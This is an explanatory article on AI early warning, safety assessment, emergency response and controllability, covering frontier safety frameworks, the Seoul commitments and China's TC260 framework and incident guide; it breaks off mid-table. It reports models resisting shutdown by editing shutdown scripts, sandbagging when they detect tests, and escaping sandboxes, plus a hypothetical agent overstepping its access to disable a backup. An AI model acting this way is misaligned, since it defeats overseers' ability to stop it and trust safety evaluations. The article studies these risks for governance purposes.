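# Risk early warning, security assessment and emergency response in AI governance frameworks

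## What early warning, security assessment, emergency response and controllability mean

Risk early warning, security assessment and emergency response are duties that governments and AI companies have written into their rules for advanced artificial intelligence, mostly since 2023. The rules mainly cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the products companies build on them. Early warning means detecting signs of danger, in tests or in use, soon enough to act before harm occurs. A security assessment is a structured check of a model's dangers and safeguards, usually before release; "safety assessment", "risk assessment" and "evaluation" mean much the same thing. Emergency response covers the planned steps for containing, reporting and learning from an AI incident. All three depend on controllability, the ability of people to direct, interrupt, restrict or shut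 down an AI system. The practices are international, though some of the vocabulary is Chinese. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes President Xi Jinping's call in April 2025 for "early risk warning and emergency response" to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

The principles behind these duties are older and much vaguer: AI should be safe, people should stay in control of it, and somebody should answer for the harm it does. Hardly anyone disagrees with them, but no inspector could check whether a company follows them. A checkable duty specifies who must act, what event obliges them to act, what they must do, usually a deadline, and a record that an outsider can read afterwards. For example, "AI should be safe" becomes "before release, test whether the model can help make a biological weapon, and publish the result".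 Human control becomes a named official with the authority to suspend the model, plus a shutdown procedure that staff have rehearsed. Accountability becomes a report to a regulator within a set number of hours. These duties don't fully capture the principles, because a company can pass every test on the list and still release a dangerous model if the list is wrong, but critics can at least identify the errors in the list.

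### One invented model, from alarm to shutdown

Suppose a company is training Heron, an AI agent that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using tools, with little human intervention. During training, testers ask Heron to help novices with laboratory work that resembles one step in making a pathogen. The company decided beforehand how much help would be unacceptable without extra protection, and it set an alert some way below that level. Heron's answers score above the alert level. Nothing bad has happened, and the early warning gives the company time to find out whether Heron would be as useful to an attacker as its score suggests.

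It spends that time on a security assessment. Biologists probe the model for weeks. Another team tries to get it to answer requests it normally refuses, and security staff check how hard it would be to steal the weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy. The company adds a filter for dangerous biology questions and tests again. A committee then decides whether the remaining danger is small enough, and approves release to business customers only.

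Two months later, the monitoring software flags unusual activity by one copy of Heron. The copy was told to speed up a customer's database, and it found a password in a file, used it to enter a neighbouring system and switched off a backup job there. Emergency response begins. Staff suspend the copy, cancel its credentials, restart the backup, save the logs, warn customers with a similar setup and notify the regulator. Afterwards they work out why the alert took six hours to reach anyone, and they add the situation to the tests for the next model.

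Controllability made all of this worth doing. If no engineer had been able to cancel the credentials, or if the only person authorized to suspend a paying customer's system had been on holiday, the alarm would have alerted the company to a problem it couldn't stop.

Most real cases are milder. OpenAI's monitoring of its own services has caught scam, influence and malware campaigns, as Zhang and colleagues recount, and Google paused its Gemini model's generation of images of people in February 2024 after a problem with the content. Zhang and colleagues sort such measures into the four phases of Chinese emergency management, which are prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, sensibly matches measures to the type of harm. For harms that are frequent and spread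 fast, it recommends focusing on quick containment. For harms that are widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing before deployment, fixing thresholds in advance and keeping the options of human takeover, rollback and shutdown.

### Thresholds and the tests behind them

The line that Heron's developer drew in advance is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or must not be released. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the testing organisation METR, includes an example from Microsoft's policy. At the policy's "medium" level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model gives some assistance to a specialist with a doctorate who is developing a known threat. At "critical", it either significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person pursuing a known threat or gives a specialist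 meaningful help towards a highly dangerous new one, and someone still has to decide what counts as "meaningful".

That is the job of a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do specified harmful things, such as aid a cyberattack or help make a weapon. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this approach in 2023, starts from an experiment that nobody should run. Give determined people without expertise the model, some money and basic equipment, ask them to produce and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group without the model. He then works down to what is practical:

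- Volunteers attempt analogous laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute.
- A human expert plays the part of a future AI in a chat with novices, so that researchers learn which steps defeat them and can build automated questions from the transcripts.
- Testers simply quiz the model on chemistry and biology, which was the most common method when he wrote.

The quiz is deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails it probably couldn't give much useful advice on weapons. Passing doesn't show that a model could, so the company then needs a more expensive test to find out.

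Results can also mislead in both directions. A model may look weak because the testers prompted it badly or gave it no tools, and it may look strong because it memorised similar questions in training. A newer and worse problem is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, as described in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would bring restrictions. The cheap tests were useful because a model's failure on them was reassuring, and such a failure is now less reassuring. This is another reason to leave a buffer, as Heron's developer did, and to act when a model nears the threshold rather than after it has clearly crossed it.

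### If the model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place

A threshold has an effect only if someone attaches a consequence to it. Karnofsky calls the combination an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or further development until it is. In his example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Y requires the developer to deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting such advice, and to store it only where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. The storage requirement is necessary because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that can meet neither requirement should not deploy or even store the model.

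Much of the appeal of if-then commitments is political. People who expect dangerous capabilities next year can sign the same commitment as people who never expect them, since the sceptics believe they are agreeing to little more than the cost of some tests. The Carnegie Endowment paper also stresses that the commitments help companies plan, because a company that expects to reach a given capability in two years knows what its security team has to finish by then. However, the commitments depend on good tests and on someone competent to judge whether the safeguards suffice, and they don't cover dangers that nobody listed.

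In practice the condition has become a little stricter. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 several developers applied heightened safeguards because a model had set off an early-warning alert or because they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold. So the working rule became "if we cannot show that the model lacks X, then Y", which is probably the only practical rule when tests are this uncertain.

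Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, such as the chance that somebody gets past Heron's filter. Company policies commonly call for assessing a model twice, first for its raw capabilities before safeguards and then for the residual risk afterwards. The second assessment may be a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The developer mostly decides what counts as acceptable. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating such decisions before release, and they note that company policies typically contain no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

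### Serious incidents and near misses

A serious incident is an event involving an AI system that is grave enough that it must be reported, though each law defines the term differently. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Most people would call Heron's intrusion a serious incident if the neighbouring system belonged to a hospital and patient records disappeared. It would be a near miss if staff restarted the backup before anyone needed it.

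Rules on AI incidents can easily leave out near misses. A World Internet Conference study defines an AI incident by its consequences, which include injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, infringement of rights and loss of property. Near misses fall outside this definition, even though their causes may be identical to those of a disaster, so any duty to share them needs a separate rule. The study assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% (seven at most) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The number whose systems would work in an emergency could well be lower, because the assessment relied on public documents.

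### How much control has to be lost

"Loss of control" is the least settled term in the field. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, so what happened with Heron would fall far short of their definition.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grades loss of control in three bands. It draws twelve concrete scenarios from a review of 130 works and compares them on severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun).

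| Degree | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering; containment is difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent and maximally severe: human extinction |

Bengio and colleagues and Apollo define loss of control differently. If people could reverse an event only at enormous cost, Bengio and colleagues would call it loss of control, while Apollo would call it only bounded loss of control. Apollo's strict loss of control is narrower than almost anyone's everyday use of the phrase. A regulator who uses the term without specifying a definition could end up requiring emergency plans for every misbehaving chatbot, or only for events as severe as extinction.

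In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) give a more practical definition for AI agents that work inside the company that built them. In their definition, control is lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. Timing matters because an off switch that takes an hour to reach can't prevent damage that takes ten minutes. They also used company policies, laws and other public material to reconstruct a generic developer's control structure and identify who held which powers. They found a named role with the power to widen a model's deployment but none with the power to narrow it, and they couldn't find who has the authority to pause. They acknowledge that such people may exist inside the companies, but nobody outside can check.

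A definition of loss of control between the broadest and the narrowest works best for comparing rules. Under this definition, loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. This includes serious but recoverable cases, which are the ones an emergency plan can address.

### Guidance, law and company policy

The same duty can appear in three kinds of document, which differ in how binding they are. Guidance is advice from a government or a standards body, such as China's AI Safety Governance Framework, and ignoring it brings no penalty in itself. Binding law, such as the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53, is backed by a regulator and fines. A frontier safety framework is a developer's own published policy linking dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards, and the developer can change it if no law backs it.

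The line between voluntary and binding rules is blurred. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it to show compliance with binding duties, while one that declines must show compliance some other way. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, which makes a company's own commitments enforceable but still lets the company choose the thresholds. This seems to be the kind of rule that legislators can pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of American state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding proposals failed and that modest ones mirroring industry practice became law. The legal deadlines did affect companies' frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that five leading developers published or updated fuller frameworks as the dates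 approached, but that these still have "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who decides.

### The Seoul commitments

Most of these company policies trace back to the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had made voluntary commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Each agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

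*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a text in AGORA, is voluntary but specific. Signatories promised to assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They would monitor how close a model was to a threshold, explain how they chose it, and continue only if residual risks stayed below it. In the extreme case they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also agreed to assign roles and resources for this work and to explain what part outsiders play. The text covers early warning and assessment but has almost nothing on emergency response, and it contains no duty to report an incident to anyone. Companies choose the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and can change their approach later if they publicly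 explain why.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies that had published a framework as of September 2024: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the coding start-up Magic. By December 2025 METR counted twelve, and four more organisations had joined the original sixteen signatories. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) dates more than half of the announcements to 2025, so the deadline probably prompted some of them.

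That leaves eight of the twenty signatories without a framework, a figure that Zhang and colleagues still gave in June 2026. According to METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the eight have published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. These six include all three Chinese signatories. Of the other two, IBM has summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Some of the twelve published frameworks also lack elements that the signatories promised in Seoul. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them and conditions for halting deployment in nine. It found conditions for halting development in eight, so fewer than half of the signatories have said publicly what would make them stop building a model.

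## China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from version 1.0 to 3.0

In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for China to build systems of technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI. He was speaking at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, where Zheng Nanning gave the expert briefing. That July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Zheng warned that people could lose control of AI that keeps improving itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue on AI safety in China.

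Xi's three items have since become part of national guidance. The fifth principle in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) repeats them, adds laws and regulations, and states that their purpose is to keep AI under human control at all times. The first version of the framework came out in September 2024, before Xi's speech, and new versions followed in September 2025 and September 2026. The third version has a scheme for grading risks and a separate appendix on agents, but it still has no legal force.

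### Who wrote it, and what it can make a company do

China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards body, produced the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The official release notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre among the bodies that worked on version 3.0, along with the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, other research institutes and companies.

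In a state television interview reposted by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, gave two reasons for companies to follow the framework even though it is only guidance. Supervisors can use it as a standard for assessing companies, and a company that follows it voluntarily can earn its customers' trust. The first reason is probably the stronger, since a dissatisfied regulator can cause a company more trouble than a sceptical customer can.

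The framework can also lead to standards. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work, predicted in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that version 2.0 would prompt new national and industry standards. It also reported that TC260 was inviting experts to help write a standard on classifying and grading AI applications. TC260 issued a practice guide to AI emergency response in the same month as version 2.0, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. A statute is further off. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

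In a state television report carried by 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described three layers of checks, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, from the CAC's support centre, conceded that China urgently needed to fill gaps in routine professional testing. He named poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. These are basic things to test, and third-party verification and regulatory review can't be worth much until someone can test them routinely.

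### From a future scenario to reported behaviour

Version 1.0 appeared on 9 September 2024. Its stated purpose, according to the English text in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), was to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 proposal for international cooperation on AI, and to promote consensus among governments, companies and researchers. *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, highlights a "people-centered approach" and the "principle of developing AI for good". TC260 concentrated on flaws in the technology and dangers in its use.

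TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources by itself, replicates itself, develops self-awareness and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control. The Straits Times identifies this as the first explicit loss-of-control scenario in a Chinese framework of this kind.

Version 2.0, released in September 2025, added to the scenario that the AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. TC260 also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert interpretation on the CAC's website, this principle is meant to guard against threats to human survival and development. The other changes were more practical. SESEC notes that version 2.0 went further on grading, which version 1.0 had only introduced as a concept, and organized its advice by stage of a system's life instead of by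 type of stakeholder. Wen adds that it paid more attention to knock-on effects, such as harm to employment and ethics, and set out basic principles for trustworthy AI.

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. It revised the framework again mainly because of agents. AI had gone from "answering questions" to "performing tasks", as the preface puts it, and dangers in cyberspace were spreading to the physical world. The preface also addresses the worry Zheng had raised in Shanghai. It says AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will go beyond what humans can foresee and control.

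The biggest change is in a box headed "unexpected autonomous behaviour". In 2024 TC260 was writing about what some future system might do. In the box it reports things that models have done, citing accounts from the industry:

- Some models refused to stop after a user ordered a shutdown, and altered or disabled the shutdown script so that they could carry on with the task.
- Some recognised that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or disguised what they had done in order to get a more favourable result.
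- Some exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and entered real systems outside, a reference to the sort of break-out that several developers disclosed in 2026.

TC260 rightly concludes that such behaviour threatens people's ability to operate and interrupt a model, as well as the validity of safety tests. The threat to safety tests is easy to overlook. A model that fakes a poor result on a dangerous-capability evaluation disables the early warning before anyone needs to shut it down.

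The box has limits as evidence. TC260 names no models, gives no rates and speaks only of "individual" models, so a reader can learn that these things happen but not how often, or whether Chinese models do them as readily as American ones. (In August 2026 a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got past a sandbox at the British AI Security Institute, so the problem isn't only American.)

### Five principles and three classes of risk

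The five principles of version 3.0 are general, but a few contain details that matter later:

1. **Be tolerant and prudent, and ensure safety.** Regulators should give new technology room for mistakes, for instance in supervised "sandboxes", and act promptly on risks to the public, national security or human survival.
2. **Follow the risk, and stay agile.** Authorities should grade risks, match measures to the grade and keep adjusting, an approach that TC260 compares to running alongside someone.
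3. **Combine technology with management.** Developers, service providers and users each have their own safety responsibilities.
4. **Cooperate openly.** China wants international rules, with a leading role for bodies such as the World AI Cooperation Organization.
5. **Ensure trustworthy use and prevent loss of control.** This is the home of Xi's monitoring, warning and response systems, and it singles out agents that get out of control.

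TC260 then sorts the risks into three classes according to where they come from.

| Class | Where the danger comes from | Examples in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities | Invented facts, poisoned training data, stolen weights, models that deceive their evaluators |
| Application | Error, misuse and malicious use once people put AI to work | Hijacked agents, robots that injure people, automated cyberattacks |
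| Derivative | Effects on society as a whole | Disruption of social structures, the environment, culture and ethics; AI that escapes human control |

Loss of control, in the broad sense, appears in all three rows. TC260 classifies a model that refuses instructions as an inherent risk, an agent that launches a cyberattack on its own initiative while pursuing a legitimate goal as an application risk, and AI escaping human control altogether as a derivative risk. Separating them is useful in practice because the developer can retrain the model and the operator can cut the agent's permissions, but neither can do much alone about AI in general escaping human control.

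The entry on safety mechanisms describes problems with both closed and open models. The developer of a closed model designs the safeguards alone, and outsiders struggle to audit them. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model, and the developer can't repair every copy. Open models are the greater problem for emergency response, because a developer that discovers a dangerous fault in one can't recall it.

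Embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body such as a robot or a vehicle, now has its own category under application risks. TC260 lists four types of trouble:

- Interference, poor light or a deliberate trick can mislead the sensors.
- A wrong decision or a hardware fault can damage property or hurt someone.
- People can become emotionally dependent on a companion or care robot, and after an accident it may be unclear who is responsible.
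- A failure in one machine can spread through a fleet, for example in a warehouse or on a production line.

The fleet case is the one where early warning has most to offer, since there is a moment when only one machine has failed.

### Grading a system

A list of risks gives an inspector no idea which systems to look at first. The grading scheme is supposed to fix that. Version 2.0 introduced it, and version 3.0 keeps the same three dimensions in its second principle and devotes Appendix 1 to the subject. In plain terms, a grader works through these steps:

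1. **Application scenario.** Where do people use the system, and what could a mistake do there?
2. **Level of intelligence.** How capable is it, and how much does it do by itself?
3. **Application scale.** How many people or organisations use it or depend on it?
4. **Risk level.** The grader combines the answers into a single level. The scale in version 2.0 has five: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.
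5. **Measures.** The level decides how strict the safeguards should be.

Suppose a hospital group wants an agent to order and adjust medicines for patients in forty hospitals. The scenario is among the most sensitive civilian uses, because a wrong dose can kill. The level of intelligence is high, since the agent reads records, plans and places orders without anyone approving each one. The scale is large but not national. "Major" seems about right on the 2.0 scale, although a grader could defend "considerable" because forty hospitals are a small part of the Chinese health system.

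The grade depends on how a model is set up and used, so one model can have many grades at once. If a pharmacist has to approve every order, the agent does less by itself and "considerable" becomes easier to defend. A trial on one ward with the pharmacist in place might be "moderate". If the hospital's press office used the same underlying model to tidy up its newsletter, the grade would be "low".

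The basic rule is that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk level. In the 华侨网 interview, Wen describes this as a "dynamic balance", with stricter safeguards where the risk proves high and lighter ones where it proves low. Li's three layers suggest how this could work in practice. A "low" newsletter tool might need only the company's own assessment. The "major" medicines agent would be an obvious candidate for third-party verification and a visit from the regulator, along with a rehearsed way to stop all orders and return to manual prescribing. The follow-on standards will have to set the requirements for each level, and until they exist, two honest companies could treat the same grade very differently.

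A more serious problem with grading by use is that two of the three dimensions, scenario and scale, describe what happens after release. A powerful new model still in its developer's laboratory has no customers and no real application scenario, so it rates very low on both. Yet the break-outs that TC260 itself describes happened during testing. Capability thresholds, which developers in other countries use, fit that situation better because they are based on what a model can do before anyone deploys it. However, grading by use can identify a mediocre model in a dangerous job, which a threshold for weapons knowledge would miss.

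### Keeping agents under control

Appendix 2 of version 3.0 is a risk management framework for agents, which at nine pages in Chinese is three times as long as the grading appendix. In the main text, TC260 locates the risks at four points in an agent's work, and the medicines agent can illustrate each of them.

The first point is identity and permissions. Someone might steal the agent's credentials, or the hospital might have given it access to payroll as well as the pharmacy. The second is reasoning and planning, where the agent can misunderstand its task or an attacker can replace its goal. For example, an agent told to cut the cost of medicines might stop ordering expensive ones that patients need. The third is calling tools, where a corrupted dosage database could give the agent false answers. The fourth is memory, where errors are hardest to clean up. If one false allergy record gets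 into the agent's long-term memory, the agent will keep making the same mistake after staff have repaired the database.

The CAC had already issued joint guidelines on agents in May 2026. According to The Straits Times, developers must get better at four things when an agent misbehaves: discovering the problem, intervening, blocking the agent and recovering afterwards. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and state that users should keep the final decision over an agent's autonomous decisions.

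These four abilities cover most of what an emergency plan needs. In the hospital, *discovering* means an alarm goes off when the agent orders ten times the usual amount of a drug. *Intervening* means a pharmacist can correct that order while the agent continues with the others. *Blocking* means cutting off the agent's access to the ordering system. *Recovering* means cancelling the bad orders, finding the patients who received the wrong dose and deleting the false memory. A hospital that could only block the agent would not know which patients it had harmed.

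Some of these measures are hard to put into practice. Models have edited shutdown scripts, so the block has to sit somewhere the agent has no permission to change, such as the ordering system's access controls. Giving users final authority provides less control when an agent makes thousands of decisions a day, because a pharmacist who approves every order within two seconds is not really making the decisions. A duty to improve an ability is also hard to inspect because it sets no measurable target, such as being able to stop an agent within five minutes.

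More detailed standards may follow. Before version 3.0, TC260 published a 90-page report on agent safety that maps 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. A time limit for stopping an agent would belong in those standards. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* interprets the report as a move from ad hoc warnings about particular agents, such as OpenClaw, towards more systematic governance.

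### How much catastrophic risk counts in Beijing

Readers of these documents disagree about how seriously to take the passages on catastrophe. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw in version 2.0 a growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Party's older preoccupation with controlling content. Version 3.0 adds evidence for their reading. It mentions risks to human survival, and TC260 calls for research into shared international norms on catastrophic AI risks.

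Yet the sentence containing that call also describes promoting AI innovation and development as the "first priority".

Xi's own statements favour the first reading. In July 2026 he told the World AI Conference that AI should "always remain under human control", and in September he pressed for safeguards on his visit to Washington, the subject of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Speeches alone are weak evidence, but in China's system thousands of officials look to Xi's phrases to learn what they may safely work on, and some have worked on AI control. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that also tests AI models, overhauled its safety benchmark in February 2026. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the new version covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. A benchmark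 takes money and staff time to build, so it is better evidence of concern than a preface.

The same think tank, CAICT, also provides some of the best evidence on the other side. It has suggested ranking risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Data leaks from chatbots in some industries rank as medium priority. Loss of control ranks as "medium-low" because CAICT considers it extremely severe but unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. This order would surprise many safety researchers elsewhere, who tend to argue that extreme severity should outweigh low likelihood. But it fits the view in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable.

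Content control is present throughout version 3.0, though less conspicuously than agents. TC260 warns that attacks on a model's guardrails or unsuitable training data may, among other harms, lead the model to produce illegal information, which in China includes political speech that the Party forbids. Development is more prominent still. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) describes safety as a core to fit inside a "flywheel" of innovation and adoption, with the purpose of keeping both going. The State Council had set out to speed up this flywheel in August 2025 with its "AI+" policy.

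National security complicates the argument because it can seem to support either side. On 13 September 2026, the day before version 3.0 came out, the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, published an essay in a government outlet calling for a comprehensive strengthening of AI security. According to The Straits Times, he warned that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger the computer systems behind China's essential services. This is real alarm about advanced AI, but mainly about how a rival might use it. The framework includes a similar concern. Among the inherent risks of AI, TC260 lists "individual countries" using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, which few people outside China would consider an AI safety issue rather than a trade dispute.

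In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked the idea as a "Cold War" tactic. The Chinese government's refusal to consider a slowdown gives critics fair reason to question how much it fears losing control of AI, but the refusal is weaker evidence than it looks. A government may believe in the danger and still distrust a slowdown that an American company proposes, particularly when the American president is also resisting curbs.

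On balance, China's concern about AI safety looks genuine and seems to have grown with each version of the framework, but it ranks below development whenever the two conflict. China's leaders appear willing to adopt tests, warnings and emergency plans, but not to slow development for them. The September summit in Washington fits this pattern. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026) concludes that neither government intends to slow down, but the two did agree on an "incident line" for AI emergencies.

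## China's emergency response guide for generative AI and the assessment rules behind it

An incident line between Beijing and Washington is useful only if people at each end can tell what has happened and how serious it is. To judge this, China has borrowed from how it handles earthquakes and epidemics. Since the early 2000s it has had a single national emergency system, which assigns responsibility, lets officials mobilise resources quickly and makes preparation compulsory, according to Zhang and colleagues. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs of them, responding and rescuing people, and recovering and rebuilding.

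China added AI to this system in February 2025, when the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a new National Emergency Response Plan. The plan lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security as areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues infer that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, meaning events with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They may be right, but the listing is weak evidence, because the list also includes data security, and most data leaks cause no deaths.

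### TC260's guide to AI incidents

TC260 turned the four phases into instructions for AI companies. It circulated a draft in December 2024 and published the final guide on 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0 of its safety framework. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* lists two audiences for the guide: providers of generative AI services and government departments that respond to incidents. Like the framework, the guide isn't binding.

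| Phase in the Emergency Response Law | Phase in TC260's guide | What an AI provider should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Preparedness | Form an incident response team; write plans for each type and level of incident; train staff and hold drills; maintain keyword and test libraries |
| Monitoring and early warning | Monitoring and early warning | Watch the model's inputs, outputs and parameters and the system's traffic in real time; set automatic alerts |
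| Response and rescue | Response | Grade the incident and activate the plan; investigate; contain the damage, if necessary by suspending the service or retraining the model; report; restore and test the service |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Review and improvement | Audit the response; share the lessons; revise the plans and rehearse them |

Nearly all the detailed duties that Concordia AI describes are for providers. The departments receive the providers' reports and have their own response measures.

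A provider that discovers an incident must first classify it, using ten categories that TC260 took from GB/T 20986-2023, an existing national standard for cybersecurity incidents. Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) names three of them: information content, data security and cyberattacks. Concordia AI mentions only the same three and gives examples: harmful or illegal output is a content incident, poisoned training data is a data incident, and tampering with the model is a cyberattack. A chatbot that teaches hacking techniques also counts as a content incident, so the example in the guide that comes closest to a dangerous capability is in the same category as illegal speech.

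The next step is to grade the incident. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) gives three criteria: the importance of the affected service and data, the seriousness of the business losses and the level of social harm. The four levels run from Level 1 ("especially major") to Level 4 ("general").

Suppose a company runs a public chatbot that answers health questions. An attacker breaks into the company's servers, copies two million users' conversations, including diagnoses, and alters the model to recommend a worthless supplement.

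1. **Category.** The break-in and the altered model make this a cyberattack, and the stolen conversations make it a data security incident. The company needs both plans, because stopping a leak and repairing a model are different jobs.
2. **Level.** Medical conversations are about as sensitive as personal data gets. The business loss is large if the service closes for several days, and some users may have followed the bad advice. TC260's example of Level 2 is a mass leak of sensitive personal data, which fits almost exactly. Its example of Level 1 is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and a worthless supplement falls well short of that.
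3. **Report.** Incidents at Level 3 and above call for an immediate report, so the company has to notify the regulator while it is still investigating. Level 4 incidents go through routine reporting.
4. **Containment and repair.** Staff suspend the chatbot, close the hole, restore a clean copy of the model and test it before reopening.
5. **Review.** The company works out why no alert went off when two million conversations left the building, and it adds the supplement trick to its test library.

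If the attacker had found only forty test accounts with invented patients, the same break-in would probably be Level 4. Cases in the middle are harder to classify, since "social harm" is vague enough for a company to persuade itself that an incident is not so serious. China's general rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents are more precise and set mandatory deadlines. Morgan Lewis' *China issues new cybersecurity incident reporting framework* (2025) lists their thresholds, which include an interruption of more than ten minutes to an entire piece of critical information infrastructure and disruption to the daily lives of more than 100,000 people. An inspector can later check the logs to see how long an interruption lasted.

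### What a model has to pass before release

TC260's guide helps companies prepare for incidents but doesn't govern whether a model may be released. The main check before release comes from an older, binding set of rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC issued in 2023 and which remain in force. They cover services offered to the public. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file the model with the regulator before release. Article 4 sets the standards the model must meet: core socialist values, no discrimination, fair commercial dealing, respect for individual rights, and adequate transparency and reliability.

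The requirement to "uphold core socialist values" is no easier to test than "AI should be safe". A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, provides the testable version, available in English translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but its stated purpose includes supporting the filing process, and Zhang and colleagues treat it as the working test for approval. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek are among the organisations that helped draft it. So are MiniMax and 01.AI, which evidently can write detailed safety rules when a regulator wants them, although they are two of the Seoul signatories that never published a frontier safety framework.

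The standard lists 31 risks in five groups, and its reference methods set a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
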